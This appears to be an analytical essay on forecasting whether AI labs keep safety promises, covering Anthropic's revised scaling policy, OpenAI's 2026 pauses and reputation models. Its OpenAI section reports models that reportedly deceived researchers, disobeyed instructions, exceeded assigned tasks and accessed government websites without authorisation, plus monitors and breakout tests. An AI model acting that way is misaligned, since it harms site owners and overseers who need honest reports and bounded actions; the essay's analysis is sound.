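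The company also kept its system for staff to report violations anonymously, and said it would pay an outside party to check about once a year whether it had followed its main procedures. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those its rivals create.

#### Later versions and a disputed threshold

Anthropic had published four more versions of the policy by July 2026. In April, it clarified that it might still pause in situations the policy did not cover, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This states an intention but doesn't restore the promise. Later in April, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for executives to choose a friendly one.

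Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted part of a public Risk Report, but it guarantees the complete report to only 200 employees. The February version had promised it to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic had earlier cited that wide readership as a protection, since employees could object if the public version left out too much.

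Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research, which determines when a model counts as "highly capable". In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The April version specified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not just in how much researchers get done. The July version excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

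That vagueness soon mattered. On 5 November 2026 the outside evaluation organisation METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that five days later Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before telling investors this, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's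 research. Outsiders will still find it hard to check a promise when the company can meet its condition before any released model does.

Outside reviewers help only if they can publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement where they might have formed their own.

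### A broken promise or an honest correction

Two people can agree on this whole history and still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's earlier promises and that abandoning them will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly ignoring the rule later. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it.

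Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees it as a correction. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. In his view, companies know too little to choose good binding rules years ahead, and may be stuck with bad ones. The old policy could also discourage honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. He has said that the biggest change in version 3 is the move away from an implied promise to pause.

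Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the escape clause had already made the promise conditional. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency. They would also have liked Anthropic to make more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum level of spending on safety goals.

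Anthropic's critics are right that it gave up something valuable, since a pause would have been a credible warning that the company thought the danger was serious. Karnofsky's case for the rewrite is also reasonable, but it supports having made a different promise in 2023 and doesn't show that people were foolish to believe the one Anthropic made.

#### Does a lawful revision count as a breach?

Anthropic had made at least two promises. One was to follow a set procedure when changing the policy, and the company seems to have kept that one. The board approved the rewrite, and Anthropic published it with its reasons for the change.

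The other commitment was to pause if Anthropic's safeguards fell short. By Anthropic's account, that had not happened. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automated research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing. So on a literal count, Anthropic had no occasion to keep or break its promise to pause.

People wanted the promise to hold when a pause would require a large sacrifice, and that count leaves this out. Anthropic withdrew the promise as that time seemed to be approaching. It is fairest to record this as a third outcome, a promise withdrawn before it had to be kept. The withdrawal should barely change a forecast of whether Anthropic will obey the rules it has in force, but it should considerably lower the estimated chance that a demanding rule published today will still be in force when following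 it requires a large sacrifice.

Putting the chance of withdrawal into the forecast separately makes the difference clear:

chance the company does what it promised = chance the promise is still in force × chance the company keeps it if so

If a lab withdraws 40% of its demanding promises and then keeps 95% of the promises still in force, it will deliver on only 57% of the demanding ones, though its defenders can truthfully cite the 95% figure.

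#### What employees said

Anthropic's staff often described the promise in stronger terms than the policy did. According to Habryka, employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

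Habryka's account of private conversations would be weak evidence alone, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly confirms it. Thomas thinks the Hubinger exchange is a poor example, but he concedes that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements presented a "much more ironclad" view of the commitments than version 3 reflects. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

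Those assurances were never strong evidence of what the board would do. The employees couldn't bind the board, and a dozen people who had all read the same document added little evidence beyond the document itself. But the assurances strengthen the complaint that Anthropic let people down, because they led some people to choose jobs or soften their criticism. Williams and Freund also fault the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

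Mowshowitz describes a similar earlier case, in which people close to Anthropic came to believe that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did. The company's defenders replied that it had never made that promise. Two cases are a short record, but they are a good reason to rely on Anthropic's published text rather than on stronger assurances from its employees.

Published text can also be out of date. Thomas recalls that by January 2025, 13 months before the public saw version 3, many staff could see early discussion of something like it. During that time, outsiders were reading a promise that people inside the company were considering replacing. This doesn't show that anyone was lying, since companies discuss many plans they never adopt.

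#### Restraint without a promise

In November 2026 Anthropic held back anyway. Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. It had already paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

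Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, yet they resemble what the 2023 promise would have required if safeguards had fallen behind. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without a hard rule. But because no rule set the terms of the delay, Anthropic alone decides when it has achieved its purpose, and an outsider reading the policy in October could not have predicted the delay.

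It also tests Mowshowitz's promise to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and sacrificed something important by doing so. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is debatable whether six weeks is long enough to meet Mowshowitz's condition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's record as mixed, writing that it sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

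Anthropic has also met some of the goals it declined to call commitments. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards, one that would match its whole programme of paid outside testers. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. This is modest evidence in the company's favour, because the outcome was uncertain when it set the goal. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require the company to stop selling anything. Its next deadline is for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to publish by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

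### How often promises are kept elsewhere

One company makes too few promises to show how often it keeps them. Researchers have counted far more promises in politics and in older industries, and the share kept varies widely with the kind of promise.

#### Election pledges

Politicians keep their election pledges more often than their reputation suggests. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Thomson, Royed and colleagues combined studies of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that researchers could check, and they compared the pledges with what governments did.

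Parties that governed alone kept the largest share of their pledges, whether or not they had a legislative majority. Several single-party British governments at least partly fulfilled more than 80% of theirs, while in some coalitions elsewhere the share was closer to half. Within coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar pledge.

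These results suggest that many promises go unkept because the people who made them lack the power to carry them out. A lab can publish a report without anyone's agreement, but may need a government's help to protect its models from foreign spies. That supports part of Anthropic's argument for the rewrite, but it doesn't explain dropping the promise to pause, since a company can always stop training its own model.

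A forecaster should hesitate to apply the 80% figure to safety promises. Political parties often pledge things they already want to do, and voters can remove a government that disappoints them. The figure also excludes vague statements, which are the easiest promises to evade.

#### Expired climate targets

Corporate emissions targets are a closer match, because companies set them voluntarily and face few penalties for missing them. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets expired in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without disclosing the outcome, and the remaining 633 (61%) met them.

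If a forecaster ignores the targets that disappeared, the success rate rises to 633 out of 721, or 88%. Some of the missing targets may have been met, but companies usually have good reason to announce a success. Anthropic's withdrawn promise differs in an important way because the company announced and defended the change, but the practical result is much the same for anyone who relied on the original promise.

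Jiang and colleagues found that the press covered only three of the 88 failures, and that there was no significant change in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage afterwards. Yet the companies' ratings and coverage had improved when they first announced their targets. A promise is least informative when making it brings a benefit and failing to keep it has almost no consequences.

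AI labs get enough attention that newspapers and specialists reacted within days when Anthropic's rewrite withdrew the promise. The company therefore lost some goodwill, though it is hard to tell how much. The loss did not keep it from listing its shares nine months later.

#### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care was the American chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself. The main trade association adopted the code after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, and required all its members to sign up. In the period studied, the association did not expel or publicly punish companies that failed to comply.

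In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using official data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They adjusted for differences such as facility size and the type of chemicals business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and, after the code began, improved more slowly.

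The study can't show that signing the code made companies worse, because dirty companies may have had more to gain from the association's good name, and the facilities reported their own emissions. But someone who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been misled. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

#### Choosing a rate for a lab's promise

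The right starting rate for a lab depends on which of these promises its own most resembles. A promise to publish a report by a certain date is specific, easy to carry out and within the company's power, so its starting rate should be at least as high as the rate for single-party governments' pledges. A promise to hold back a profitable model is more like the climate targets and the chemical code. Wang and colleagues' average score of 53% for the White House commitments is a poor substitute for either rate, because it measured what companies had disclosed.

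Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that Anthropic's promise to publish regular Risk Reports will still be in force in a year, and a 95% chance that the company will keep the promise if it is still in force. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of about 90%. For Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a clear lead, the forecaster might choose 70% and 60%, which gives 42%. The second pair of numbers is much harder to defend, because Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead and rivals could end that lead at any time.

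A lab could give observers good reason to put more weight on its promises by making them harder to withdraw. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and changes can take effect on the day the company publishes them. If any change that weakened a safeguard needed the Trust's consent and a year's notice, the company could still correct a bad rule, but it could no longer drop a rule in the weeks before it would bind.

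## Why good conduct at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes

Most of the promises that AI companies have kept required little sacrifice. Publishing a report or filling a board seat takes some work, but a company can do either without losing its lead or a large share of its income. People who rely on these companies mostly want to know whether they would keep promises that require a large sacrifice, such as holding back a model that would earn billions. Economists who study reputation have found that good conduct at low stakes can be almost useless for predicting good conduct at high stakes. In their models, the stakes are what the company would gain by breaking its word, which may be little even when the public has a great deal to lose.

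### Reputation as something to spend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives they are unsure of. The partner can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so even one with bad motives has a reason to behave well, to keep their trust. It betrays them when one betrayal becomes worth more than their continued trust.

Suppose a company's reputation is worth 10, in the same units as its profits, and it would lose all of that by breaking any promise. It makes four promises in a row, and would gain 2, 3, 4 and 50 by breaking them. A reliable company keeps all four. An unreliable one keeps the first three, because none of those gains makes up for losing 10, then breaks the fourth for a net gain of 40.

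The two companies behave identically until the fourth promise, so each of the first three has a likelihood ratio of 1. A forecaster who began 50% sure that the company was reliable should still be 50% sure, and should give it a 50% chance of keeping the fourth promise. Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the company's record of three promises kept out of three, gives 80%. If the company had kept a hundred low-stakes promises, the rule would give 99%, although the correct probability would still be 50%.

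Companies sometimes break even easy promises by mistake, so a kept promise is usually some evidence about a company's reliability. If reliable companies keep 99% of their easy promises and unreliable ones keep 95%, three kept promises raise a forecaster's confidence that a company is reliable from 50% to 53%, and 20 raise it to 70%. A long record of keeping easy promises is therefore useful evidence, but mostly because it shows that the company is well organised.

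The value of 10 comes from future business that depends on trust. If a good name earns 1 a year indefinitely, it is worth 10 to a company that discounts future profits at 10% a year. If the company expects its good name to matter for only five more years, that name is worth about 3.8, and an unreliable company would already break the third promise. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies relationships that the players' own actions can end for good. An AI company might see itself in that position if it expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of everyone else, since it would then no longer need its customers' trust.

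A growing company may also have more to lose. If its reputation were worth 60 by the time of the fourth promise, even an unreliable company would keep that promise. A forecaster therefore has to compare the temptation with the value of the reputation at the time, and can't assume that a larger temptation will always lead the company to break its promise.

### Why imitation pays

Observers know that companies have a reason to behave well while doing so requires little sacrifice, so it may seem odd that good behaviour earns any trust. The economist Reinhard Selten raised a similar puzzle about a chain store with branches in several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town, the chain has no future rivals to deter, so it will share. The rival in the second-to-last town knows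 this, so it won't expect a price war there to deter anyone either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the chain should never fight.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty changes this. If rivals think there is a slight chance that the chain actually prefers to fight, an ordinary chain gains by fighting early, because giving way would reveal that it is ordinary. Suppose each rival would gain as much from a chain that shared as it would lose from one that fought. In the model, the rival stays out if

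chance that the chain prefers to fight > (1/2)ⁿ

where n is the number of towns left. With ten towns left, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly found that a firm can gain from attacking early entrants at a loss if this scares off later ones.

A careless AI lab can use careful conduct the way the chain uses price wars. It gains by acting careful as long as its customers think it might be careful and it expects many more dealings with them. Careful conduct is therefore informative only when a careless lab would have to give up a lot to imitate it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals learn nothing from a price war in the early towns, because both kinds of chain would fight one. Near the end, an ordinary chain starts to give way some of the time, so each further fight at least doubles the rivals' estimate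 of the probability that the chain prefers to fight.

Companies in these models also do not keep their word at the steady rate that Laplace's rule assumes. In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei analyses a patient player who wants others' trust but always gains by betraying it, and who alone knows how much. When this player is doing about as well as it can, it never follows the same strategy in every round, whatever its gain from betrayal.

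### Why reputations fade

People outside a company see its conduct imperfectly, and whether a lab has an accident depends on luck as well as care. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under such conditions a player can't permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that isn't in its own interest.

Once a lab has a good reputation, it has less incentive to stay careful. Suppose 10% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones have a bad safety report in a given year. If observers are 50% sure that a lab is careful, one bad report lowers their confidence to 25%. If they are 99% sure, the same report lowers their confidence only to 97%, because they put it down to bad luck. A lab with an excellent reputation can therefore cut corners with little damage to that reputation. As it does so, bad reports gradually accumulate, and observers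 eventually work out what kind of lab it is. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extended the result to cases where the company can't tell what observers think of it.

The proof concerns what happens eventually in very long relationships. That may be too late for a regulator, because a lab could face its most tempting decision while its reputation is still high. But the argument gives a practical reason to keep checking a trusted company, since a company has more reason to avoid a lapse if it knows that a single one will seriously harm it.

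### Where the models fail

These models treat a company as a single decision-maker that compares 50 with 10. In practice, the gains and losses to the person who decides may be very different from those to the company. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may break a promise even though this hurts the company, and an engineer may refuse to approve a launch that would make the company rich. Employees also form their own opinion of the company, and they see more of its conduct than customers do. A lab that would otherwise fool the public for a gain of 50 may hold back if doing so would make half of its researchers leave.

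Habits formed on small matters can also constrain a company on larger ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A company that has often done this has the equipment and trained staff to stop a larger project. But stopping a flagship model for a year is a much bigger decision than stopping one task for an afternoon, and different people would probably make it.

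The models also assume that a company recognises temptation. NASA's managers came to treat damaged seals as normal; they were not knowingly sacrificing a reputation for gain. A lab's staff could similarly convince themselves that a danger was small, and concern for the lab's reputation would not then prevent a failure at high stakes.

Finally, every company would probably break its word if it stood to lose enough by keeping it, and outsiders are unlikely to know how much that is.

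### What expensive conduct can show

Suppose a company keeps a promise whenever it would gain less than some threshold by breaking it, and that threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Before seeing any conduct, a forecaster should give the company a 50% chance of keeping a promise it could gain 50 by breaking. Seeing it keep a promise it could have gained 4 by breaking rules out only the thresholds below 4, so the chance rises to 50/96, or about 52%.

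| Largest temptation resisted | Chance of resisting 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 40 | 83% |

In this model, only the largest temptation a company has resisted matters, not the number of promises it has kept. Resisting a temptation of size 4 a hundred times gives the same 52% as resisting it once. A costly signal is conduct that a company without the claimed disposition would lose too much by imitating. One such signal can be stronger evidence than a long list of kept promises.

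People can easily overestimate the cost, though. Holding back a product may protect a company from a scandal and earn it praise, so the sacrifice is smaller than the lost sales:

net sacrifice = profit given up − expected losses avoided − goodwill gained

In an invented example, a release would earn a company 100 but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs it 300. Holding the release back gives up the 100 but avoids an expected loss of 60, so the net sacrifice is 40. If the decision also earns goodwill worth 30, the sacrifice falls to 10. That goodwill depends on how observers react, and if they give generous credit for every delay, careless companies will find it worthwhile to announce delays too.

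The sacrifice excludes money already spent on a project, because the company can't recover that money whatever it decides. The forecaster should also measure the sacrifice by what the company could reasonably have expected at the time, so a decision that looked ruinous still counts as a large sacrifice even if it turned out to be profitable.

### OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release

OpenAI held back several different things in the summer and autumn of 2026:

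| When | What OpenAI held back | Until |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks later |
| On hold when announced on 18 August | Its largest planned run of that training | 28 August |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Each task met the rules |
| Announced 25 September | Training of its most capable models | 1 October |
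| Confirmed 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down over what its own model could do.

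In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it was not pausing all of its research, training or products. It wrote elsewhere that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls this a substantial "compute tax", though it does not apply to all of OpenAI's internal computing.

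OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra went on sale that month, less than eight weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first.

#### Why OpenAI paused in August

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI followed its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. The timing fits, since OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced the new restrictions the next day. In its announcements that month, OpenAI did not invoke the framework's escape clause about competitors. But the framework doesn't explain why OpenAI also stopped some training of other models, and OpenAI wrote that it needed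 an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

The July attack explains the wider pause better. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't notice the break-in at the time. OpenAI gave both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for its new safeguards, though Astra had no part in the attack. A company that stops after an embarrassing failure may be careful, or it may just want to avoid another. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its own tests found a danger that nobody outside the company knew about.

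OpenAI also faced political and legal risks. Before it announced the pause, more than 1,000 technology workers had petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders had urged the labs to pause, according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. Lawmakers were pressing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Breaking into other organisations' computers can lead to lawsuits, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that feared further claims would have wanted tighter controls whether or not it cared about safety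 for its own sake.

OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people who had worked on safety or ethics and recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would leave if it didn't pause. If he is right, keeping those researchers made up for some of what OpenAI lost by pausing.

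OpenAI did take some competitive risk. Four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI could not count on its closest rival to stop too, which makes its decision better evidence than joining an industry-wide pause would have been. By 2 September Anthropic had also paused some training (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic probably took less risk, because its main rival had already slowed down.

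Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. Her view deserves some weight because she has little reason to flatter him. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was less impressed. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying that the labs had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier, and "didn't do it themselves". Both can be right, since a pause can improve a forecast of how OpenAI will respond to a failure without excusing the failure.

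Suppose 80% of careful labs and 50% of careless ones would pause for two weeks after such a public failure. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which raises a forecaster's probability that the lab is careful from 50% to 62%. If the Astra results had come without a scandal, perhaps only 15% of careless labs would have paused, compared with the same 80% of careful ones. A pause by OpenAI in that case would have had a likelihood ratio above 5.

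#### The September cancellation

Pausing did not solve OpenAI's security problems. In September, one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused training again. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again in future. It resumed training on 1 October, after teams of agents had tried to break out of the strengthened environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

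During this second pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

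When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it gave up the extra profit from selling that model instead of GPT-6 until a better version was ready. Cancelling a finished model sounds more expensive than pausing for two weeks, especially as OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help, and its annual developer conference was a day away (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). But customers already had new products to buy, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further GPT-6 models the week before.

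A model that deceives its users and opens applications without permission is also a bad product. Many careless companies would hesitate to sell one, particularly on the day they were apologising to a government for similar behaviour. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also dated 28 September, apologised because the company's models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. Another scandal in October would have been very expensive, so OpenAI may have given up little on balance.

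If 70% of careful labs and 35% of careless ones would have cancelled the model, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying this by the 1.6 for the August pause would raise a forecaster's probability that the lab is careful from 50% to 76%. That increase is too large because the lab made both decisions under the same pressure. The July attack and the disclosures that followed made caution easier both times.

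Together, the decisions are fairly good evidence that OpenAI will accept delays of several weeks, and give up an intermediate product, when a model behaves badly in tests and the company is under scrutiny. This evidence is useful because a lab could have ignored the tests. The decisions are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that passes most of its tests, has no close substitute and would put the company well ahead of Anthropic. If short pauses become routine at OpenAI, a forecaster should expect more of them, but each will add little evidence about whether the company would accept a long one.

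### Anthropic's refusal of the defence department's terms

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to drop them and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk. That designation is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

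Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

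The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic risked. It was worth at most about 1.4% of the company's annual revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion. The designation was far more serious because it could drive away defence contractors and other customers who worked with the government. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

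The refusal also had benefits. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and giving in might have angered employees who had joined Anthropic because of its principles. Amodei argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so refusing may have protected the company from blame for a fatal error. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so the dispute did not ruin it. But its leaders could not have known in February that the company would survive, when the government had told them what it would do and they had a day left to give in.

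This makes the refusal a stronger signal than OpenAI's pauses. The pressure on OpenAI in August and September mostly favoured caution, whereas in February the government was pressing Anthropic to abandon its limits and threatening to punish a refusal. If half of the labs that would hold to such limits under threat refused, and only 10% of the others did, the likelihood ratio would be 5. A forecaster who had given Anthropic a 50% chance of being a lab that would hold to its limits under threat would then raise that to 83%.

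That forecast is about whether Anthropic will keep limits on how a powerful customer uses its models. The refusal is much weaker evidence about whether the company would slow its own research while rivals went ahead. Anthropic could lose even a very large customer and still build the most capable model in the world. In the week of the refusal, it dropped its promise to pause, partly because it did not want to stop while competitors continued. Forecasters should treat the two decisions separately, because a company can hold firm on how its models are used while changing its plans for how fast to develop them.

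Anthropic could still face larger temptations of the same kind. For example, the government could threaten to cut off the company's access to chips, which would endanger its place at the frontier as well as its revenue. The February refusal should make a forecaster more confident that Anthropic would resist such a threat, but by less than it does for another contract dispute. To predict whether either company would keep a promise to give up a year's lead, a forecaster has to rely mainly on the base rate, because neither has yet resisted a temptation close to that size.

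## Combining record, commitments and incentives in one forecast

A base rate is only the start of a forecast. The forecaster can then adjust it for what this company has done, what it has promised and what it stands to gain. The steps are:

1. Fix the question, including the date and what would count as a yes.
2. Choose a reference class and take its base rate.
3. Adjust for the company's record.
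4. Adjust for its commitment.
5. Adjust for its incentives.
6. Check that no fact has gone in twice.

Each adjustment multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, as Bayes' rule requires.

### A worked example

Larch, an invented lab, has set a danger threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework and promised to hold back any model that crosses it. A forecaster wants to know whether Larch would hold such a model back for 30 days. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

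The exact question might be, "If Larch's tests show before the end of 2027 that a model has crossed the threshold, will Larch keep that model from all outside customers for at least 30 days after the result?" If no model crosses the threshold, the forecaster cancels the question. The question should use the threshold in today's framework, or Larch could avoid a "no" by raising it the week before the result. Larch could also put off running the tests, so the forecaster might also count a published finding by an outside evaluator.

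The forecaster starts with a reference class of companies that found a serious danger in a valuable product when no law required them to delay it. Suppose 30% of them held the product back for a month or more.

Larch has twice postponed minor releases to finish its tests. If 60% of the labs that would hold back a dangerous model have a record like that, and 40% of the labs that wouldn't, the ratio is 1.5. The written promise gets a ratio of only 1.3 because Larch can amend it on the day it wants to release. A rival also plans to launch a similar model within weeks. If 30% of the companies that held back were under that kind of pressure, and 60% of those that went ahead, the ratio is 0.5.

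| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds of holding back | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Record | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Commitment | 1.3 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Incentives | 0.5 | 0.42 | 29% |

The three ratios multiply to 0.975, so the forecast barely changes. Considering all three was still worthwhile, because a forecast based only on Larch's record and promises would have been 46%.

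A stronger record would raise the forecast. Suppose Larch had once kept its best model off the market for two months while a rival overtook it. Suppose also that 40% of labs that would hold back have done something like this, compared with 10% of labs that would not. The record ratio is then 4, and the forecast rises to 53%.

Nobody can estimate these ratios precisely, so it helps to try a range of values for each. If the record ratio is between 1.2 and 2, the commitment ratio between 1.1 and 1.6, and the incentive ratio between 0.3 and 0.8, the forecast is between 15% and 52%. The extremes are unlikely, since all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a forecaster who reports only "29%" is overstating what they know.

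### Counting each fact once

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier facts as given. The ratio for the commitment should be

chance of the promise, given the record, if the lab would hold back / chance of the promise, given the record, if it wouldn't

Suppose the same cautious executive ordered Larch's two delays and wrote its promise. Most labs with an executive like that would have both the delays and the promise, so someone who already knows about the delays learns little from the promise. If the promise's ratio, given the delays, is 1.05, the forecast drops from 29% to 25%.

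Incentives are the easiest factor to count twice. If most companies in the reference class also had a rival close behind them, the 30% already includes the effect of competition, and the incentive ratio should cover only how much worse Larch's situation is than theirs. Similarly, if the forecaster had used only companies that had promised to wait, the ratio of 1.3 for Larch's promise would have to reflect how that promise differed from a typical one.

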